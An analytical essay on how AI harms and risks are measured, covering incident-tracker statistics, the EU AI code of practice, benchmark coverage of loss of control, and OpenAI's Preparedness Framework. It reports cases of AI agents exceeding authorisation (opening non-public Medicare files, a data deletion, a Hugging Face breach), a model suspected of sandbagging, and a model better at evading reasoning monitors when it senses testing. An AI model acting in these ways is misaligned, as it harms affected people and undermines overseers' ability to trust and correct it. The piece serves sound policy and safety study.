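*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses MIT's tracker, where severity describes the damage. The data contain 1,498 incidents up to June 2026. Each incident has three ratings for each of ten types of harm, covering direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. The observed ratings run from 0 to 5, and the main analysis uses levels 1 to 5.

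A Lorenz curve shows how unequally a quantity such as income is divided, and the Gini index reduces the curve to one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once. For each type of harm, the researchers made a table with five rows for the severity levels and three columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm, and entered the number of incidents in each cell. One of their indices, the relative distance-Gini, measures how unequal the rows are:

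R = (1 ÷ 2dn²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √[Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² ÷ āₛ²].

Here *n* is the number of rows (5), *d* is the number of columns (3), *aᵢₛ* is the count in row *i* and column *s*, and *āₛ* is the average count in that column. The double sum goes through every pair of rows.

If all the incidents are at one level, that row has five times the average count in every column and the other rows have none. The distance between the full row and an empty one is 5√3, or about 8.66. The double sum counts each of the four such pairs twice, so R is 8 × 8.66 ÷ 150, or about 0.462. The result is the same whether all the incidents are negligible or all are catastrophic, because the formula doesn't use the severity level itself.

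Environmental harm came first in the study with 0.4612, almost the maximum for this table. The reason is that nearly every incident did negligible environmental damage. An undated page of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports only one incident with a direct environmental score above 1. The study's separate AIH scores, which here do reflect how severe the damage was, give nearly the opposite order:

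| Type of harm | AIH for direct harm | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.2499 (lowest) | 0.4612 (highest) |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 0.4592 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 0.4377 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 0.3909 |
| Malicious content | 0.3588 (highest) | 0.3592 (lowest) |

The two rankings of the ten types are the reverse of each other, except for one neighbouring pair. With the study's other main index, the normalised volume-Gini, they are reversed without exception.

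Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration does not by itself mean greater severity, prevalence or importance, but they suggest that the categories with the highest concentration may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. Ranking dangers by concentration would mean ranking them partly by how rarely they were serious. These figures are not a reason to worry about AI's effects on the environment or on infrastructure, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

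### A harm with no cases

Both studies face a more basic limit when a harm has never happened. Suppose a regulator builds a simple index by multiplying the number of recorded cases by their average severity on a five-point scale:

| Harm | Recorded cases | Severity | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | 300 | 2 | 600 | 60% |
| Fraud | 100 | 4 | 400 | 40% |
| Misalignment catastrophe | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

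The figures are invented. The last row stays at zero whether the annual probability of a catastrophe is one in a million or one in a hundred. Raising the severity from 5 to 5 million would not change the result either, because the severity is multiplied by zero.

The published indices cannot score a harm with no recorded cases, so it is left off the list. AIH divides by the number of cases of that type, and the distance-Gini divides by their average number, so both would require dividing by zero. An analyst could add an imaginary case, much as Laplace's rule does, but the harm's weight would then come from the analyst's assumption rather than the records.

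Giudici and colleagues distinguish harms, which have happened, from risks, which may happen, and say that managing AI risk requires evidence on both likelihood and severity. A ranking of past harms is legitimate if its users treat it as one, but it introduces bias when a government uses it to divide a budget across all AI risks. Vei and colleagues suggest that the European Union could use their framework to prioritise mitigation. Neither study gives an example of an authority that has acted on such a ranking, so this case, unlike Texas City, shows only how the bias could arise.

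### What the records miss

The records are incomplete even for harms that do happen. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. The deletion at PocketOS made a good story because it took nine seconds and ended in a confession, but an agent that slowly corrupts a company's accounts may never make the news.

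Trends in the totals are also hard to interpret. An OECD team found that the number of reported incidents was rising but was stable relative to all the AI-related news events the monitor detected. The rise may therefore reflect greater coverage of AI, although the number of news events is a poor measure of how often people use AI systems. Shares can mislead too. The share of incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation rose. More reports of fraud could lower the share of failures even if failures were becoming more common.

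Disclosure is selective because companies often decide whether anyone hears about an accident. Crane chose to publish his, but another founder might keep quiet to avoid alarming customers, and an AI developer has an interest in not publicising its agents' mistakes. These gaps give some support to the argument that the available evidence about AI is biased, though they don't show in which direction for any particular harm.

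Incidents can also be missing from public records because they are discovered or disclosed late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. For at least ten weeks, an analyst using public records would have counted no such incident. The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for only four days after first registering it. That suits accidents that become news at once, but corrections and consequences often come later.

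### What mandatory reporting would change

The EU AI Act makes some of this voluntary disclosure a legal duty. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and less time if it involves a death or disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, without undue delay, to the European Commission's AI Office.

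The main gain is that a company could no longer hide a serious incident just to avoid embarrassment. Authorities would also receive technical details that journalists rarely obtain. A deadline could shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case, which lasted between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned what its agent had done. But the 15 days start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so only better monitoring of its agents could have shortened the earlier period in which OpenAI didn't know.

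The Medicare case might have fallen outside the Act anyway, because it happened in Australia and opening files is not necessarily a serious incident under the Act's definition. The deletion at PocketOS would probably not qualify either, because a general coding tool is not normally a high-risk system and the company recovered its data. Many routine agent accidents would therefore still reach the databases only through the press. Authorities also don't have to publish every report they receive, so researchers outside government might see little improvement in their data.

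Mandatory reporting would make records of serious harm more complete, which could make the scores in the first two rows of the invented index more accurate. The score for a misalignment catastrophe would stay at zero until one happened.

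## The EU code of practice and the tests available to meet it

The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate each model and reduce its "systemic risks", whether or not anything has gone wrong. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm that are specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign must still comply with the Act.

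### Four compulsory risks

Signatories must assess four "specified" risks for every model that the code's safety and security chapter covers, whether or not the harm has ever occurred:

| Specified risk | What developers must consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes such attacks or accidents much easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
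| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The code includes misalignment from the start, unlike a ranking by recorded incidents. It lists misalignment as a source of loss of control, along with deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the default list makes companies consider more kinds of risk than before.

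For each risk, signatories write scenarios, gather information, test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". Past incidents are one of eight suggested sources of general information, along with others such as forecasts and interviews with experts. Where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, signatories recognise a precautionary principle and agree to take account of where research and adoption are heading.

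A compulsory list of risks corrects measurability bias in a company's choice of which risks to assess. It has less effect on how thoroughly the company assesses them, because the code also makes scrutiny proportionate to the risk. A developer that already believes loss of control is very unlikely could do a thin assessment and call it proportionate, although it would have to justify that to the EU's AI Office.

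### Measurable tiers

Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, they define tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They also estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. If a risk is unacceptable, they may not go ahead with the model until they have reduced it. They must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.

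The tiers must be measurable. This prevents a company from reinterpreting a vague limit once a model reaches it, but it could also reintroduce measurability bias. Developers must define the tiers by a model's capabilities but need not include its propensities (what it tends to do). A tester can measure a capability by telling the model to try its best. It is much harder to find out whether the model would evade oversight without being asked to. A developer could therefore meet the requirement on loss of control with a tier based on the length of task the model can complete alone, while learning little about misalignment.

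For systemic risks outside the four compulsory ones, signatories may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The code thus requires measurable limits for the compulsory risks, while under OpenAI's own framework a risk must be measurable to be tracked. This difference matters for loss of control, because a signatory to the code that has no good measure of it must find one and can't drop the risk.

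Developers still write the tiers themselves. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that relying so heavily on the industry's discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents. They also think the Act assumes that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is doubtful for agents that adapt as they work.

### Fundamental rights

Fundamental rights is one of the five broad types of risk the code names. Signatories must consider discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression when they draw up their own list of possible systemic risks, but they decide which of these qualify. None of the four compulsory risks is mainly about rights, although the definition of harmful manipulation mentions them.

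Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the problem to the Act, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Regulators identify these models mainly by whether training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But a smaller biased model can also discriminate on a large scale if many employers and lenders use it. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act's definition overlooks such cases, along with large-scale false output and harmful interactions between AI systems.

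Other parts of the Act do address discrimination, for instance through the rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, the code's thin treatment of rights matters more.

Measurability bias is a poor explanation for this gap, because researchers have measured discrimination far more often than loss of control, yet the code requires assessment of the less measurable risk. The legal definition explains this choice at least as well as the opposite error, overweighting a vivid scenario, because loss of control is arguably specific to the most advanced models and discrimination isn't.

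### What the best-known benchmarks test

The usefulness of a duty to assess loss of control is limited by the tests available. Many of these are benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In 2025, researchers checked how far six benchmarks that AI developers often cite in their published reports would help them meet the code. The six contained 194,955 questions. MMLU was by far the largest, with 115,700 multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams. BBQ was second, with 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. The other four test common sense, difficult reasoning, expert knowledge and resistance to popular misconceptions.

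The researchers used a language model to label every question with the capabilities and propensities the question tested. Their list had 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than the final code lists. One missing entry is the capability to cause serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights, so the study can't show how well the benchmarks cover it.

| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share per benchmark |
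|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing several media, such as text and images | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 | 0.8% |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.2% |
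| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Control of physical systems | 277 | 0.2% |
| Tool use | 191 | 0.1% |
| Adaptive learning | 169 | 0.1% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking | 15 | 0.1% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.2% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading oversight; self-replication or self-improvement; AI research; collusion with other AI; conflict with other AI | 0 each | 0% |

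The last column gives each benchmark equal weight so that MMLU does not dominate the results. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a question can have several labels.

The researchers picked out the seven categories that seemed most relevant to loss of control. Together these had 844 questions, or 0.4 percent of the total. But 813 of those were labeled as misalignment questions, and most of them tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Knowing these theories does not show that a model will follow instructions. Without the misalignment questions, only 31 remain, about one in 6,300 of the total.

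The much higher figure for harmful manipulation, 88.2 percent, comes almost entirely from counting hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. It also includes some questions more than once because they have several labels. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, concern manipulation, persuasion or deception as such. The benchmarks hardly test any of the four compulsory risks directly.

The study's broad definition of hallucination also inflates the figure for that category. It treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so most of MMLU counted as a test for it. A stricter definition would shrink hallucination, the largest category, but the number of questions on loss of control would stay the same.

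### Can a language model do the sorting?

No team could have read nearly 200,000 questions by hand in a reasonable time. The researchers instead had experts label a sample of 597 and compared three language models with them. The best was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

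If two people agree on 90 percent of cases and chance alone would produce 60 percent agreement, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and researchers usually regard both values as good agreement.

Those overall scores mostly reflect the common categories. The full set had only five questions labelled as testing autonomy, so a sample of 597 would very probably contain none of them. The experts' sample therefore gives almost no evidence about whether Gemini can recognise such a question. Gemini also missed about a quarter of the capability labels the experts gave.

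The researchers argue that their zeros would hold even with a significant error rate. They are probably right, but the content of the benchmarks is a better reason to believe the zeros. Nobody would expect a law or chemistry exam to test whether a model hides its actions from its supervisors. If Gemini missed a quarter of the relevant questions throughout, the 31 would become about 41, which would not change the conclusion.

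The choice of benchmarks limits the finding more than the choice of classifier does. The study covered the tests that developers most often cite in public, but left out the specialised and often confidential evaluations that some of them commission from outside organisations such as METR. It therefore shows that a developer could publish good scores on many well-known benchmarks without having tested for loss of control, but not that no developer tests for it.

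Such a column would not count as a full assessment under the code, because signatories must include open-ended testing. The European Commission lists methods such as adversarial testing, simulations and "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. Elsewhere in the code, a new model can count as "similarly safe" to an older one partly because it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Its developer may then be excused from giving outside evaluators access after release. If the benchmarks for a risk are poor, this rule could exempt a model that needs outside evaluation.

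### Narrow tests of present harms

Loss of control is an extreme case, but tests cover familiar harms unevenly too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81 percent) tested only for risks the designers had defined in advance, such as offensive language in response to a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 searched for new forms of a known risk. Five examined problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, and two looked for failures nobody had anticipated.

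Everyone can run a fixed test and compare results, so the 81 percent is not alarming by itself. But readers can mistake a good score for evidence of general safety, and benchmark designers do little to prevent that. Only 34 percent of the benchmarks explicitly stated which risks they covered.

Most benchmarks also didn't measure how severe a failure was. In 79 percent of them, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, so an insult and usable instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure. BP's injury rate had the same defect, since a death and a cut finger counted equally. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

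Yu and colleagues recommend combining a failure rate with an estimate of how often the situation arises in real use. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 percent of dangerous requests, and one conversation in a thousand contains such a request, about one conversation in 100,000 will produce a dangerous answer. The method works for harms that depend on what users ask. For loss of control, nobody knows how often a model in use will have an opportunity to escape oversight, so the calculation can't be completed, however good the benchmark is.

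Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a similar concentration in AI ethics. They collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers and sorted them by 11 ethical principles:

| Principle | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability | 79 | about 10% |

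Some measures belong to more than one principle, and the first four principles account for about 90 percent of the measures. The collection ended in February 2024, so it has little information on tests of recent agents.

The number of measures is a poor guide to how seriously researchers take a principle, because fairness has many competing definitions that each need their own formula, and one good measure of sustainability may be worth more than ten near-copies of a fairness measure. But the measures were also uneven in what they assessed. More than half assessed the model itself and 43 percent its output, while only a quarter dealt with the interaction between people and that output. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that convenience, precedent and the available tools often determine what people measure, which describes the streetlight effect.

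Many of these neglected harms are already happening, so the lack of a past catastrophe can't be the only reason there are so few tests for loss of control. A model's answers are easier to collect and score than what happens to its users or what it would do with more freedom.

### An open dashboard

More recent work has begun to organise tests around the code's four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to the four risks and ran them on 18 models. A public website gives the results as scores out of 100, where higher scores mean safer behaviour, and lets visitors see which benchmarks produced each score. Loss of control has its own score, which ranges from 25.2 for Mistral's models to 75.4 for Anthropic's.

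A model may have seen a public benchmark during training, so the researchers excluded the original wording from the final scores. They reworded or reframed each item in four ways, then placed it in a simulated workplace with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task. This setting resembles an agent's work more closely than an exam question does.

Visitors can also switch from the average result to the worst case, which uses only a model's lowest score on each item. If a model behaves safely in four versions of an item and unsafely in the fifth, it gets 80 on average and zero in the worst case. Switching to the worst case lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Some drop was inevitable, since a minimum can't exceed an average, and adding more versions could only make it larger. A human checker also judged that 17 percent of a sample of altered items no longer tested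 the same harm, which could account for part of the difference. Even so, it is a problem if a model behaves safely only under some wordings, and the average conceals it.

Another control lets visitors include how capable the model is. The formula is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where *s* is the safety score, *c* is a general capability score and *w* is the weight the visitor chooses. With *s* = 80, *c* = 60 and *w* = 0.5, the score is √(80 × 40), or about 57. At *w* = 0 only behaviour counts, and at *w* = 1 only capability does. No test result can determine the right weight. A reader who worries about what a powerful model might do in situations that nobody has tested has a reason to raise it.

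If no benchmark covers a harm, the dashboard cannot include it and the harm can't lower a model's grade. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that some harms may be weakly represented or absent. They asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate how well they understood it. All but one were confident they knew what a score meant, but only 10 were confident they knew what it did not represent. On the question about missing data, 12 gave one of the two highest ratings. The sample is small and participants judged their own understanding, but the results suggest that displaying the evidence openly isn't enough to make its gaps obvious.

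### The American framework and unmeasured risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals with such gaps more directly in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Under the framework, being unable to measure a risk does not mean that the risk is high or low, and organisations should document the risks they cannot or will not measure.

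A company that followed this advice would write "not measured" beside misalignment in its risk register instead of inventing a score of two out of five. This avoids the second step of the McNamara fallacy and makes the later steps harder to take, because a board that reads "not measured" every year is less likely to conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

But the NIST framework has no compulsory list of risks, and it does not set out what a company should do after recording that it cannot measure one. A company could record that it has no way to measure loss of control and release the model the same day. A signatory to the EU code must first decide whether the risk is acceptable and give its reasons. The code would be safer if its tiers included something like the NIST rule on recording unmeasured risks, so that a developer that measures only capability has to state that it has not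 measured what the model is inclined to do.

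## OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be measurable before it can become a Tracked Category, one of the risks to which the company gives the closest attention. The framework is OpenAI's voluntary policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI adopted the rule in April 2025, three months before the European Commission published its code, and it gives measurement a larger role than the code does.

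All the risks in the framework are potentially catastrophic, so measurability bias here would mean favouring some catastrophes over others, rather than everyday accidents over catastrophes. OpenAI requires a way to test for a risk but no record of past cases, and it acknowledges that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five of these conditions:

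| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can test for the capabilities behind the harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario reaches the threshold for severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it has begun |

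OpenAI counts a risk as "measurable" if it can create or adopt "capability evaluations that measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe ...". The evaluations therefore have to measure what a model can do, but need not measure how likely it is to do it.

The definition also allows for tests that OpenAI could build but hasn't yet. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is stricter, describing Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". The difference matters to a researcher who has a good idea for a test but hasn't finished developing it.

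Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria can become Research Categories. OpenAI sorted them as follows:

| Capability | Status | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Help people create biological or chemical weapons |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Carry out or scale up cyberattacks |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Speed up AI research, including work on itself |
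| Long-range autonomy | Research | Complete a long series of harmful actions without human direction |
| Sandbagging | Research | Deliberately underperform on tests |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Deceive overseers or sabotage controls |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Help people create nuclear or radiological weapons |

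Misalignment has no category of its own. The capabilities that would make a misaligned model most dangerous are mostly in the Research group, but self-improvement, which OpenAI links to the risk of losing control of AI, is in the Tracked group.

### What each status requires

OpenAI tests new frontier models against two thresholds in each Tracked Category. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

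These thresholds can lead OpenAI to delay training and use more computing power. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a hold on its largest planned training run, and new monitoring that used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The threshold was only part of the reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' breach of Hugging Face.

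For each Research Category, OpenAI has committed to studying how the harm could happen, developing better tests and publishing summaries where feasible. It also lists possible responses. If a model sandbags, for example, testers should work around this or assume a cautious upper limit for its true ability. If a model already rated High in a Tracked Category can undermine safeguards, the safeguards must withstand that ability. But Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds, and OpenAI has set no deadline for developing the missing tests.

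### The case for the rule

A threshold cannot bind a company if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that is "likely to escape human control". A manager who wants to release a model can say that escape is unlikely, and no colleague can prove that the company has broken its promise. If the promise instead concerns a model's ability to break into well-defended software, a colleague can test the model on such software.

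A bad test can be worse than none because it may stop a harmless model and pass a dangerous one, and staff who see several false alarms will start to ignore the test. OpenAI can therefore reasonably say that a risk needs a decent test before it gets a threshold, and that Research Categories exist so that somebody develops that test.

OpenAI has done a great deal of work on risks it does not track. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, spends about 50 pages on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model. These pages come before the chapter on the Preparedness Framework. The tests cover, among other things, whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its work. They are strong evidence that OpenAI still cares about risks it does not track.

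The framework also addresses misalignment indirectly. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The ailabwatch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described this as much better than the previous version's single sentence on alignment, but still called the new framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks".

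### The case against it

The previous version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a Tracked Category for Model Autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI split it up, kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category, and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to research. It explained that nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how these two would lead to severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risks.

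Measurability was not the only reason for the changes. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and, in the company's view, needed a response from society as a whole. Its reasons concerning nuclear weapons were mixed. OpenAI pointed out that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting, which makes the risk harder to measure but doesn't make an attack less harmful. It also cited the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, which makes an attack less likely.

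OpenAI also seems to have applied the criterion unevenly. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. No test measures that directly, so in November 2026 OpenAI used substitutes, such as having the model find out why old experiments had failed and speed up the training of a small language model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought these tests were good enough only in combination with the staff's experience of using the model. If rough substitutes are acceptable for self-improvement, they might also have been acceptable for autonomous replication, though OpenAI could reply that it had a clearer understanding of how self-improvement could cause harm.

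Sandbagging is a strange candidate for lower priority, because tests in the Tracked Categories are reliable only if the model tries its best. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on one set of OpenAI's biological tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. The results may differ only because the evaluators used different tests, but nobody can interpret the scores with confidence without knowing whether the model sandbagged.

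A dispute in February 2026 provides the best evidence that the rule affected a decision. OpenAI had just rated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, and critics said it had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this.

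The framework's wording allows both readings. Its list of safeguards for High cybersecurity does not mention autonomy, but the description of the risk beside it does. On OpenAI's reading, a safeguard against misalignment depended on a Research Category capability for which the company had set no threshold, so outsiders could not tell what would have counted as demonstrating it. OpenAI may still have been right about the model. But when a company requires a safeguard only after someone demonstrates a capability, and has no agreed way to demonstrate it, the lack of a test makes it easier to go without the safeguard. This comes close to the third step of the McNamara fallacy, presuming that what cannot be measured is unimportant.

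OpenAI could avoid this by keeping measurable thresholds and also requiring a basic set of safeguards for any severe risk it can't yet test, until it has a test that justifies removing them. It already reasons this way about some capabilities. In 2026 it reported that it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

### A second framework

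That statement comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published on 28 May 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The new document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation because the EU's compulsory list includes both. It also uses a much lower threshold of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

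| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with the law |
| Threshold of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Partly under self-improvement, partly under research | A category with three tiers |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | A category, with an "exploratory" approach |

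A model in the lowest tier for loss of control deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to. In the middle tier it can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. In the top tier it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and people who monitor it can't reliably tell whether it is evading their control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. They also have the same weakness as other limits based on capability. Researchers can measure how well a model hides a flaw in code when told to, but they can't easily find out whether it would hide one unasked.

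The tiers show that OpenAI could write down levels of concern about loss of control before it had good tests for them. It did so when regulators gave it a list of risks that it could not shorten. But writing a tier is much easier than enforcing one, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's defence of its rule. OpenAI said in its 2026 announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

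### The promised revision and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 18 August 2026, in its account of the pauses, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to revise the framework and said it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, but the company insisted that the team still existed.

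The stronger emphasis on alignment soon affected a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

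No Tracked Category covers a model's tendency to stay within an authorised scope. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can give up a release over a risk that its formal rule does not track. But the model had failed a test, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI is free of measurability bias. The harder case would be a model that passed every alignment test but whose developers suspected it knew it was being tested.

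Part of that problem arose with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI found, in the passages Mowshowitz quotes from its safety report, that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading people who monitored its written reasoning. OpenAI published these results and strengthened its monitoring. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold at which results like these would by themselves prevent a release.

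OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by the end of November 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, links to the April 2025 version. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still divides its capability tests among the same three Tracked Categories. The measurability criterion therefore seems to remain in force, and no Research Category has become a Tracked Category in 19 months.

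### Perplexity as a shared threshold

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds, based largely on perplexity. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Programs divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* steps, then

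perplexity = exp[−(1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ].

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is easy to compute, but it is hard to compare between companies because it depends on how their software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's perplexity on a 100-token passage is 4. If another company's software divides the same passage into 150 tokens, and its model gives the whole passage exactly the same probability, that model's perplexity is about 2.5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that comparisons between laboratories are difficult and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on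 a TechCrunch report. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

OpenAI would use perplexity to decide when a company must provide evidence of safety. At the first threshold, that evidence would concern whether people can still monitor the model. This may resemble measurability bias because perplexity does not measure a model's aims, but the easily measured quantity would trigger a duty to investigate a less measurable one. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a risk must have its own capability test before it gets a threshold. The proposal could fail if a company made its model much more capable through better reasoning, because perplexity might then hardly change and never trigger the duty.

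### Anthropic's rating in words

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 took a different approach from OpenAI's, rating the risk of misalignment in words, as "low". A company that uses verbal ratings can include a risk it has no number for. It also has to reach a conclusion about misalignment itself, not just about capabilities that a misaligned model could misuse.

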